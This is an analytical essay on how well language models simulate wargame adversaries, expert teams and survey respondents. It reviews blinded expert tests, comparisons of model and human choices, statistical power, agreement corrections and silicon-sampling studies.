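No human team played Russia in the same game, so nobody knows whether experts would have made the same remarks about one. Deniable pressure may be the obvious strategy in that scenario. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a different wargame about Svalbard in which people played Russia, and they too set out almost at once to split NATO while staying below the threshold of war. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is loose. But if most competent players would adopt that strategy, the fact that experts recognise it is weak evidence that the model resembles Moscow in particular.

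The Arctic game did not compare human and AI teams side by side, though the institute had run such a comparison before. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a December 2023 game in which a human team and an AI team each played the US National Security Council. Staff members played China and answered each council separately, turn by turn. Other researchers have gone further and compared the choices of models and human experts numerically, as in *Human vs. Machine* (2024).

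The attachés had also just played against the opponent they were judging. Some said that the speed of its replies created constant pressure. That may make for a good exercise, but the speed comes from the software, and a real Russian government would need time to deliberate. The attachés also knew they were facing an AI system, so some may have found it "logical and measured" because many people expect that of a computer. Others may have been impressed that it could play at all. Wolfe says that the experts agreed on some points and raised widely different concerns on others, but gives no numerical ratings. Wolfe also uses phrases such as "some participants", so a reader can't tell whether a criticism came from two people or twelve.

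The model may also have been cautious because the prompt penalised escalation. Wolfe acknowledges this and suggests that the cause could also be language models' tendency towards reasoned, consensus-style answers, which comes from the text they were trained on. One game with one prompt is not enough to separate these two causes. It also cannot show that the model inferred on its own that Russia prefers to stay below the threshold of war, because the designers had already built in a reason to stay there.

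Wolfe sensibly responds to the criticism by recommending that the prompt include a profile of the leader, sensitivity to humiliation, and triggers for sudden, disproportionate action. But if the institute writes the experts' picture of Russia into the prompt, the same experts' approval will show that the opponent has been calibrated to their picture, not that the picture is correct.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) makes this point more generally about simulated participants in behavioural research. It classes expert appraisal as "heuristic" validation, along with tests of whether judges can tell simulated answers from human ones. Such checks can be useful for exploration, but even under good conditions they cannot guarantee that a model is free of systematic bias.

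### What a stronger expert test would need

Expert approval is stronger evidence that an opponent is faithful when the experts would rarely approve an unfaithful one. Suppose they would approve 90 per cent of faithful opponents. If they would also approve 80 per cent of unfaithful ones, because any fluent account of deniable pressure sounds Russian to them, then a reader who initially thought the opponent 50 per cent likely to be faithful should raise that to only 53 per cent after the experts approve it. If they would approve just 20 per cent of unfaithful ones, the reader should raise it to 82 per cent. The Arctic game gives no estimate of how often its experts would approve an unfaithful opponent, since they saw only one opponent.

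The organisers could estimate it by including opponents they know to be wrong. They might run the Svalbard crisis several times each with Russia played by the language model, by human Russia specialists, and by decoys. One decoy could be a model that plays a generic great power under a Russian flag. Another could be a model given a detailed but false profile, such as that of a Russian leadership that mainly wants to restore trade with Europe. If experts approve the decoys as often as the other opponents, they are responding to fluent writing or to the scenario.

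The judges should be people who did not play in the game. They should read complete transcripts in random order, without knowing who or what produced each one. An editor should first remove giveaways such as response times and the model's habitual formatting. Each judge should rate the transcripts alone before discussing them with the others. They should rate specific features separately, such as the timing of threats, the response to humiliation and the use of back channels, so that a convincing style doesn't hide unrealistic decisions.

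The organisers should also report how far the judges agree, after allowing for chance. A common measure for two judges is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each call 80 per cent of transcripts realistic, they will agree on 68 per cent of them by chance. An observed agreement of 76 per cent therefore gives a kappa of only 0.25, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

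Close agreement among judges, such as Russia specialists, does not show that they are right. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), five psychologists independently rated 20 generated accounts of a working day, written for personas with different degrees of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), without knowing which persona each account was for. Their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper cautions that this shows only that they applied the rating instrument consistently, and does not validate the personas against the behaviour of people with ADHD.

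In *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) designed a test with several of these features for computer-controlled enemy aircraft in pilot training. Machine learning produced some of the opponents, and professional developers produced the others, which served as the baseline. Human pilots flew against both kinds in a simulator. Separate assessors then scored recordings of the fights using a structured form that Toubman had developed with four former instructor pilots.

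Toubman compared the scores with an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test can miss a large difference when there are few ratings, so finding none is poor evidence that two opponents are alike. In an equivalence test, the researcher decides in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, say half a point on a five-point scale, and the new opponent passes only if the data show that the true gap is probably smaller. In Toubman's design, a pass would mean that the learned opponents are about as good as professionally written ones. The design does not compare either kind with real enemy pilots, though that may not matter much for training.

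*Quantification of Game AI Performance for Junior Leadership Training*, a defence study that predates language models, included a "group Turing test", named after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. It compared infantry sections made up entirely of people, entirely of AI soldiers, or of AI soldiers under a human leader. The AI played teammates, not adversaries. No published study appears to have tested a language model as a wargame adversary in a blinded comparison with human-played opponents and decoys.

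### What blinded tests have found elsewhere

The closest study, *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), built a simulated witness on which lawyers can practise depositions, the sworn interviews held before a trial. It tested the witness using transcripts from American opioid litigation. Each evaluator saw some background, the preceding exchange, the lawyer's next four questions and two sets of answers to them, one real and one simulated, in random order. The evaluator then chose the more plausible set, or said that both were about equally plausible or that neither was plausible.

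| Judge | Pairs | Chose simulated | Chose real | Tie | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practising associate | 50 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Senior litigator | 49 | 16 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Senior arbitration counsel | 50 | 0 | 45 | 5 | 0 |

The associate and the arbitration counsel judged the same 50 pairs, but their totals mean they agreed on at most 15. The counsel had an engineering background and had worked on legal simulations, so probably knew what to look for. But there was only one person in each role, and Vetticaden and colleagues rightly decline to say why the verdicts differed. The litigator's figures aren't a direct replication either, because the team had revised the simulated answers in the meantime. Still, researchers who had recruited only the first two lawyers would have concluded that practitioners can't tell simulated answers from real ones. A wargame test should therefore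 include some judges who know Russia and some who know how language models write.

One set in every pair was real testimony, so in the 13 cases in the "neither" column, a practising lawyer judged implausible something a real witness had said under oath. Real leaders also do things that specialists would have called out of character beforehand. A panel that marks down every surprise will favour an opponent that behaves as the textbooks describe.

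Short excerpts can also hide faults. Vetticaden and colleagues tracked emotional tone across whole depositions and found that it was smoother and varied less in simulated witnesses than in real ones. A statistical analysis could separate the two groups. The measure is exploratory, but the fault resembles the evenness that the Russia specialists complained about. Four answers are too few to reveal it.

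Raters may even prefer the simulation to the real actor. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of questions to advocates at the US Supreme Court, some from the justices and some from models that imitated particular justices. Counting a tie as half a win, the best simulator won 55.6 per cent of its comparisons and the real justices won 41.1 per cent of theirs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the models probed the argument at every turn, as instructed, while real justices sometimes make procedural remarks. None of the raters had argued before an appeal court, so they may have favoured questions that fitted their idea of how a justice behaves.

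Zhang and colleagues then provoked the same simulators. In some tests the advocate broke courtroom decorum, and even the best simulators objected less than 40 per cent of the time. In others the advocate made political remarks that should have angered the justice being simulated, or dropped the client's case and argued for the other side. The simulators challenged these less than 10 per cent of the time. Wargame organisers could test AI opponents in the same way. If NATO suddenly offered to hand over Svalbard, a simulated Russia that carried on with its cable surveys and press releases would fail the test, even if its earlier moves had looked typically Russian.

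Passing for human is also much easier than passing for a particular person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people hold five-minute conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time. Participants judged GPT-4.5, when instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, to be the human 73 per cent of the time. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, trained models on recordings of court hearings, school boards and a district council, and online workers often could not tell short simulated excerpts from real ones. But a separate program correctly identified which member of the meeting each simulated remark was meant to imitate only about a third of the time, even for the best model.

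Wargame organisers could give their experts the same task. They would have a model play Russia, China, Iran and an invented state in equivalent crises, remove the names from the transcripts, and ask the experts to pick out Russia.

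## Do AI players make the choices that human players make?

Choices are easier to score than a panel's opinion of a transcript because they can be counted. Researchers can give human teams and a language model the same crisis and the same list of actions, then compare how often they choose each action. This tests criterion validity, with the human choices as the outside measure.

The largest comparison of AI players with national security experts appears to be *Human vs. Machine*, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford tested three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Later studies have had the same problems of interpretation.

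### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

In the game, Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near Taiwan and fire on one of its helicopters. The 214 players had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and were divided into 48 teams. Each team acted as the deputy cabinet officials who advise the president. In the first move, the team recommended rules of engagement, including how much control to give a new AI-enabled defence system. Whatever the team recommended, the second move began with news that the system had opened fire and caused heavy Chinese casualties. The team then chose a response from options that ranged from diplomacy and economic incentives to cyber operations and invasion. The two moves offered 21 actions in total, and a team could choose several.

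The organisers also varied three facts at random: how accurate the defence system had been in testing, how much training its crew had, and whether China wanted to seize control of the strait or keep things as they were. Each model played each of the eight combinations ten times, for a total of 80 games per configuration. A single model wrote the whole discussion among six invented team members and then stated the team's decision. The researchers drew the members' backgrounds from data on the real players.

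GPT-3.5's choices differed significantly from the experts' on 5 of the 21 actions, GPT-4's on 11, and GPT-4o's on 12, so the newest model differed most often. Even if people and models had played identically, about one of the 21 tests would have shown a significant difference by chance, so 11 or 12 differences are far too many to attribute to chance.

Some differences between the models' and the experts' choices persisted however the researchers varied the set-up. In the first move, all three models chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often let the AI system pick targets while a person controlled the firing. In the second move, all three more often expanded domestic arms production. The models also differed from one another, so changing the model would have changed how the simulated American government behaved. GPT-3.5 favoured calling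 up civilian reserves, GPT-4 favoured domestic intelligence work and GPT-4o favoured clandestine operations.

The simulated discussions were also unlike human ones. In the sample transcripts, almost every official spoke once, named a preferred option and agreed with the others. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when the prompt stressed that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. Longer dialogue still led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, but it also led to more actions in total, which took all three models further away. The researchers chose a dialogue length after seeing these results, so part of the reported agreement with the experts may come from that choice.

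In another test, the researchers described every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" or every member as an "aggressive sociopath". Neither description made a statistically significant difference to any model's choices, but Hogan and Brennen's dove and hawk leaders went to war at very different rates. One possible reason is that Hogan and Brennen's model played a single leader whose goals were stated in his persona, while the models in the Taiwan game wrote for a committee with official roles and a list of presidential priorities. Whatever the cause, analysts cannot use a simulation in which pacifists and sociopaths act alike to predict how a change of personnel would alter a government's behaviour.

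### What "no significant difference" can hide

GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, but this does not show that it behaved like them, because a significance test with only 48 teams can easily miss a large difference.

Take an action that about half of all teams choose. The standard error of the difference between the human rate and the model's rate, which measures how far it would typically stray through luck alone, is

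√(0.25/48 + 0.25/80) ≈ 0.091

or about 9 percentage points. A difference counts as significant at the usual level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 18 points here. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing that threshold, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 26 points. If experts would hold fire in 37 per cent of games and the model in 63 per cent, a study of this size would still miss the difference about one time in five. It would miss a true difference of 10 points about four times in five.

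Even with an unlimited number of simulated games, the smallest difference that researchers could reliably detect with the same 48 human teams would only fall from 26 points to 20. To reliably detect a 10-point difference, they would need about 390 human teams and as many simulated games. These figures are somewhat lower for actions that nearly everyone or almost no one chooses.

Showing that two players are alike requires an equivalence test like the one Toubman planned for simulated enemy pilots. If the test allowed a difference of 10 percentage points either way, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the true difference would have to fall between −10 and +10. In the Taiwan game, the interval for an action that half the teams choose extends about 15 points to each side of the observed difference. Even if the experts and the model had chosen such an action at exactly the same rate,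 the interval would have run from about −15 to +15 and the model would have failed the test, so the study could show that the two differed on these actions but not that they were alike.

The same caution applies to the three facts that the organisers varied. Among the experts, China's intentions had a significant effect, while the accuracy of the defence system and the crew's training did not. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, which *Human vs. Machine* treats as evidence that the models could broadly simulate human play. But if the teams were split evenly, only 24 of them saw each version of a fact, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 40 percentage points on a given action. In two of the three agreements, then, neither group showed an effect large enough to detect.

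Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, tested whether GPT-4o reproduced how people's background or personality changes their response to a foreign-policy experiment. Human and simulated results fell into the same category in 91 of 108 comparisons (84 per cent), but in all 91, neither the people nor the model showed a significant effect. The model missed all six of the significant effects found in people and produced eleven others that people did not show.

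### Newer models against student teams

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models with students in four crisis simulations from American graduate programmes. The simulations covered the Middle East, the rivalry between the United States and China over Taiwan, the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States in which the actors were companies and relief agencies. Each actor was played by a group of students, who chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus each round. The researchers gave the models the same reading material and menus, and counted how often a model and the students chose exactly the same action.

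Agreement ranged from 0.25 to 0.54 in the first round and from 0.16 to 0.33 in the second. It was highest in the wildfire scenario and lowest in the Arctic one, where tension over Greenland had divided the United States and its European allies. This is discouraging for wargames because the models matched human players best when the actors mostly had reason to cooperate.

A model that picks at random will sometimes agree with the students, so the raw scores need the same correction as Cohen's kappa. With four equally likely options, chance agreement is 0.25, and the best scores from each round become

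(0.54 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.39

(0.33 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.11

In other words, the best model covered 39 per cent of the distance between random choice and perfect agreement in the first round, and 11 per cent in the second. The same correction gives these figures for all six models:

| Model | Round one, raw | Round one, corrected | Round two, raw | Round two, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
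| Gemini 3 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 3 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.23 | −0.03 |

The menus actually had between three and six options. If all of them had three, the two best scores would fall to 0.31 and zero, and if all had six, they would rise to 0.45 and 0.20. Chance agreement also rises when students and model favour the same options. If each chose the four options 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent of the time, they would agree on 36 per cent of decisions by luck, and a raw score of 0.33 would be slightly worse than chance. There is some sign of this in Gemini's first-round score, which fell from 0.54 to 0.41 when Solopova and colleagues gave equal weight to every action instead of every decision. The drop suggests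 that the model did best on the common choices.

The second round had only 45 decisions, so a score of 0.33 means 15 matches. The margin of error runs from roughly 20 to 47 per cent, which is too wide to tell whether the best models beat chance. In the first round, 34 matches out of 63 is clearly better than chance.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people agree less as a crisis grows more complex. Two features of the design could also produce this decline. The wildfire simulation had only one round, so the scenario with the highest agreement counts only towards the first-round score. If Gemini matched 13 of its 18 wildfire decisions, for example, its agreement in the other three scenarios fell from 47 per cent in the first round to 33 per cent in the second. The published prompt also asks for both rounds in a single reply, so models that followed it made their second-round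 choices without knowing the results of the first. The students heard and discussed those results before they chose again.

That prompt also asks the model to play a think tank analyst who decides for every country in turn, whereas each student group represented one country and could not dictate the others' moves. A fairer test would use a separate prompt for each country and add each round's results as the game went on.

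Exact agreement is also a harsh measure because it gives a close choice no more credit than a distant one. In the first round of the Taiwan scenario, the students playing the United States chose the mildest economic option, sanctions on members of the Chinese Communist Party, and so did ChatGPT. Claude pressured allies to limit trade with China, one step up the instructors' severity scale, and Grok cut semiconductor exports by half, three steps up. Claude and Grok both score zero on exact agreement, but a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close answers, would give Claude more credit than Grok.

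The most serious gap is the lack of a second student group for each actor, so the study cannot show how often two groups of students would agree with each other. If two groups playing Russia would agree only 55 per cent of the time, a model that agrees with one of them 54 per cent of the time matches it about as well as the other group would. If they would agree 90 per cent of the time, the same model is doing badly.

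No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 Taiwan game with newer models and expert teams. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tests eight models in a dispute over Greenland, but compares their moves with a dataset of real crises between 1945 and 2015, not with the moves of people playing the same game.

### Sequences, spread and responses

A model can escalate as often as human teams do overall and still be a poor guide to how an opponent will follow up its last move. Suppose half of all human teams escalate at every move and the other half never do. A model with a 50% chance of escalating at each move will match the overall human rate. But a human team that has just escalated will certainly do so again, while the model will do so only half the time.

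The Taiwan game allows a check of this kind. Lamparth and colleagues sorted the actions into aggressive and de-escalatory, then calculated how often a team was aggressive in the second move, given what it had done in the first.

| Players | Actions with no significant difference from experts | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
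| Experts | – | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

GPT-3.5 had the most frequencies that matched the experts', but GPT-4 was closest to the experts in how the second move followed from the first. This ranking is tentative because the experts' figure of 0.65 could plausibly be anything from 0.50 to 0.78. The "aggressive" category is also broad, covering 12 of the 14 options in the second move, including intelligence gathering and an option to preserve the status quo.

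Averages can also hide a lack of variety. If one real government in ten would respond to a blockade with missiles, a model that always sends a protest may be close to the average but useless for contingency planning. Several recent studies suggest that simulated players vary too little. In the game Colonel Blotto, players divide a fixed budget among several contests and win those in which they outspend the opponent. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament in which language models' allocations clustered tightly around a few numbers, while people's varied. In one round, 89 per cent of the models' allocations ended in 0, 1 or 2. Stronger models may not help, since *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a body of research in which models become more deterministic as they grow more capable.

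Groups of models have the same weakness, and the harmony seen in the Taiwan discussions persists in newer models. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, replacing each participant with an agent that started from that person's initial answer. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, people reached full agreement 51 per cent of the time. Agents running on a DeepSeek model reached it 85 per cent of the time in ordinary mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode. On a disguised version of the puzzle, whose answer the model could not have memorised, 74 per cent of the groups in reasoning mode unanimously chose a wrong answer.

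*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on political topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents' initial views were about a third as diverse as those of human participants. Discussion then moved the agents slightly further apart, whereas it usually brings people closer together. A simulated cabinet may therefore reproduce neither the initial disagreement among real ministers nor the way they resolve it.

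The foreign-policy experiments that Zhu and colleagues simulated come closer to government decisions. The original experiments, by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, included 406 groups of equals and 365 groups in which advisers counselled a leader. Each group considered a gamble with lives in an epidemic, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost; a military incident, with or without deaths, that might have been deliberate; and a proposal from either a friendly or a rival source. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o agents the same roles and problems. Members of simulated groups disagreed less than people did on the incident and the proposal, and the variance of their answers on the proposal was less than a third of the human figure. They disagreed more than people did on the epidemic gamble. Only about half of the eligible groups produced answers complete enough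 to compare.

These experiments also test how players respond when one fact changes, which is often what a planner most wants to know. The effect went in the same direction for human and simulated groups in five of six comparisons, and fell in the same category (positive, negative or not significant) in four. In one of the two mismatches, deaths made human groups of equals more likely to think the incident was deliberate but had no significant effect on the simulated groups. In transcripts, the agents focused on the phrase "without further information" and called for an investigation. That is arguably better judgement than the humans showed, but a model standing in for people should reproduce their suspicion.

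A model can react to changed conditions as people do and still attack far more or less often than they would. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), the main effects of changing the conditions of a security game were stable across different models, but this does not show that any of the models attacks as often as people would. A model can also match how often people attack but react differently when conditions change, since similar answers can rest on quite different priorities, as Chupilkin (2026) points out in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. A planner who wants to know whether a new missile battery would make an attack more or less likely may only need a model that gets the direction of the change right, but predicting whether an attack is likely at all requires one that also attacks about as often as people do.

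Even when a model predicts the correct direction, it may add little to what a few human players would reveal. Zhu and colleagues took small, unrepresentative samples of the people who had answered alone and used the model's predictions to adjust the results. The adjustment brought the estimate closer to the full human result in 41 per cent of 120,000 trials and increased the average error.

### Are the human players a good yardstick?

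In the Taiwan game, both the experts and the models played American officials. The organisers scripted China's actions in two versions. Even a perfect match would therefore have shown only that a model could play American deputies the way a group of experts with a largely American outlook does. It would not have shown that the model could play Xi Jinping's government, the role an American planner would normally want to fill. The student groups did play China and Russia, but they were studying at American universities and had read a short briefing.

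An AI player that matches students' choices may not match those of military officers. In *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) gave military officers and students at an American public university the same counterterrorism problem. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, while more than 90 per cent of the officers recommended doing something. The officers were also more willing to accept a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. A model that reproduced the students' answers perfectly would have overstated the share of officers who recommended doing nothing by more than 23 percentage points, about as large as the differences that the Taiwan game could reliably detect. The study compared two groups on one problem, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other decisions.

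Broader evidence on whether ordinary people respond as elites do is only partly reassuring. Kertzer collected experiments run on both ordinary people and elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups responded significantly differently to only 19 of 162 treatments, or 12 per cent. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result survived many checks, but that most of the treatments had affected neither group. After they excluded unsuitable cases and pooled similar ones, elites and the public differed significantly in 12 of the 28 cases where the treatment had affected the public, and in 19 of the 30 where it had affected the elites. Two groups that both ignore a treatment will look alike whatever their real differences, as the experts and GPT-4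 did when both ignored the crew's training.

The higher figures probably exaggerate the gap. Selecting cases in which elites responded strongly also selects some in which their response only looked strong by chance, and the public's response will tend to look weaker in comparison. The true rate of disagreement is probably between 12 and 63 per cent, and these data do not narrow that range much.

Guntermann and Lenz also compared the choices that elites and the public made when no treatment was applied. Across the experiments, the two sets of choices had a correlation of 0.87, so options that are popular with the public tend to be popular with elites too. But the correlation would be a perfect 1 even if officers favoured force 20 percentage points more often than the public on every question. Ordinary players are therefore a better guide to which options a government will prefer than to how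 often it will choose them.

It is less clear whether such findings carry over from one country to another. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, observe that international relations has lagged behind neighbouring fields in testing this, and that many studies changed the design between countries or gave little reason for their choice of countries. Their four experiments, as Zhu and colleagues note, produced effects in the same direction across varied countries. That supports using players from another country to learn how a government might react to a changed fact, but it gives much less support for using American experts to estimate how willing Beijing is to fight.

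Human players may choose differently from the real actors they represent, and that difference can add to the model's difference from the players or offset it. Suppose experts playing China attack in 40 per cent of games, while the real leadership would attack in 20 per cent of such crises. A model that attacks in 25 per cent of games and one that attacks in 55 per cent both differ from the experts by 15 points, so a comparison with human players gives them the same score. But the first model differs from the leadership by only 5 points, and the second by 35.

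Former officials, or specialists who have spent years studying the leadership in question, would probably be a better benchmark than students. But they too would be guessing what the real leaders would do, which is why forecasting researchers have had to test human role-players against the outcomes of past conflicts.

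## Can a language model stand in for particular people, and does that extend to leaders?

Surveys record real people's own answers, so researchers do not have to rely on players who can only guess what the real actor would do. They can describe one respondent to a model, ask it the same questions and compare its answers with that person's. Researchers have done this with many thousands of members of the public and, more recently, with company executives.

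### How silicon sampling works

Silicon sampling means using a language model to answer a survey as people with given characteristics would. The name comes from *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They turned the recorded characteristics of each real respondent in American surveys, such as ideology, party, race, sex, income and age, into a few first-person sentences. The text stopped where an answer should come, and the model completed it.

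In one test, researchers asked GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, to complete a sentence with four words that typically describe supporters of the Democratic Party. Writing as a young, upper-class white man who was a strong Republican, it answered "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". The researchers did this for every respondent in a real survey and compared the simulated answers with the real ones.

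Using real respondents' characteristics also corrects for the fact that people who write on the internet are not typical of the population. The share of the simulated population that gives answer v is

P(v) = Σ P(v | b) · P(b)

where b is a set of characteristics, P(b) is the share of the population that has them, and P(v | b) is how often the model gives the answer when prompted with them. The sum runs over every set of characteristics. The survey supplies P(b), so the result is accurate if the model gets P(v | b) right.

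Early results were encouraging. Argyle and colleagues hired 2,873 people to judge lists of four words without telling them who had written each one. The judges thought people had written 61.7 per cent of the real lists and 61.2 per cent of the simulated ones. In another test, recounted by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Tastes without distinction*, the simulated respondents had an average 39.1 per cent probability of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 40.4 per cent among the real ones. But the prompts for such simulations usually include a person's party and ideology, which largely predict how they vote. Argyle and colleagues also said that their results do not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

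### Averages, relations and individuals

A simulated survey can match the real one at three levels. It can match the population's average answers, the relations between answers (for example, whether people who want a larger army also want to use it), or the answers of each individual. Suppose four people say whether their government should raise defence spending and whether it should send troops to help an ally. Two models then simulate them:

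| | Real answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, no |
| Ben | Yes, yes | No, yes | No, no |
| Cara | No, no | Yes, no | Yes, yes |
| Dev | No, no | No, yes | Yes, yes |
| Share saying yes to each question | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Share giving the same answer to both | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Individual answers correct | – | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Both models get the averages exactly right. Everyone in Model A's population wants one policy without the other, which is true of no real respondent. Model B reproduces the link between the two answers but is wrong about every individual. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) likewise warns that a simulated person can pass at one level and fail at another. A pollster may need only the averages, but an analyst predicting what Ana will do needs a model that matches individuals.

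Models have done best at predicting averages, including changes in averages. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects, and had GPT-4 simulate the participants. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. GPT-4o did far worse on the group decisions that Zhu and colleagues simulated. A high correlation shows that the model tends to predict larger effects where the real effects are larger, though the predicted sizes may still be wrong.

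### Matching answers but not respondents

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tested whether simulated populations contain the same kinds of people as real ones. It used 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey (2,594 respondents) and the 2024 American National Election Studies (5,453). Six models simulated groups of 100 people who shared certain characteristics, such as women in their thirties. Each simulated person answered one question at a time and saw up to three of their own earlier answers.

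The researchers then looked for the simulated person whose 100 answers were closest to each real person's. They calculated

coverage gap = (distance from real people to the nearest simulated person) / (distance from real people to the nearest other real person)

Both distances are 95th percentiles, so the measure concentrates on the people who are hardest to match. A score of 1 means the simulated group covers the real one as well as a second group of real people would.

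| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A second group of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that links pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

Drawing each answer independently means picking a person's view on abortion without regard to their religion, yet this method covered the real respondents better than any of the six models. The comparison favours the statistical methods, because only they could use the real answers of the people they were trying to match. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers so that every question had the correct distribution, the models beat independent drawing but still lost to the statistical model that links pairs of questions. The remaining error must therefore lie in how the models combine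 answers.

Some models generated mostly typical people, which left unusual real people without a match. On the election survey, others generated people unlike anyone in the real sample. Adding more simulated people improved results slowly, and three models still scored above 1 after generating 10,000 people to cover each group of 100. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are stronger than the six main models, did slightly better than independent drawing, but only on the election survey. Neither beat the statistical model on that survey or the World Values Survey.

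### When the country's name does the work

An AI-played opponent usually has a nationality, so it matters how much a model relies on that one fact. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested this with the European Social Survey. Two models answered 42 questions in the role of 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. Each prompt described the person with 20 facts, including age, education, income, political leanings and household size.

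The political facts in the prompt were the person's left-right position and whether they felt close to a party, without naming the party.

For each question, Wang compared the 30 simulated national averages with the real ones. The median correlation was 0.44 for the better model. Wang also compared simulated and real individuals within each country, and the median correlation was no higher than 0.028 for either model, which corresponds to less than 0.1% of the variation. A simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached a median of 0.21.

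Wang then varied the description. With only sex, age and birth year in the prompt, the median correlation between national averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and richer descriptions brought no consistent further gain. The country's name alone also gave 0.52. The model mostly relied on an assumption about the country, which details of the person's life did little to change. Even at the national level, averaging the real answers of neighbouring countries gave more accurate estimates than the model did.

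Both models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, are small and old, and stronger ones may use personal details better. Still, the result suggests that in a long biography written for a simulated general, the word "Russian" might have more effect than all the rest. The wording of the answer options also matters. The better model ranked countries in the wrong order on 11 questions, and 10 of these used scales that ran against the direction of the question. Most of the reversals disappeared when the prompt named both ends of the scale in words.

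### Predicting answers to new questions

A model should predict a person's answers better if it knows some of that person's opinions. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested this with a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three models five demographic facts about each respondent and the person's answers to 28 questions, then asked the models to predict the person's answers to 14 others. They also told the models how the whole population had answered.

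| Method | Exact answers correct |
|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest answer | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss | 51.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 58.3% |

A random forest is a statistical method that combines many decision trees. It learned from the complete answers of about 960 other respondents each time, an advantage that the language models did not have. Ku and colleagues stress that the best model came within about 6 percentage points of it, or roughly 90 per cent of its score. By the same calculation, always guessing the commonest answer achieves 80 per cent of its score. The best model covered a little under half of the distance between the two:

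(52.1 − 46.6) / (58.3 − 46.6) ≈ 0.47

Accuracy also varied greatly by topic. The three models averaged 67 per cent on which party would do most to improve welfare, and 23 per cent on where the respondent stood between independence for Taiwan and unification with China. The second question's 11-point scale makes an exact match harder, but it cannot explain most of the gap, because the random forest got 56 per cent on the same scale.

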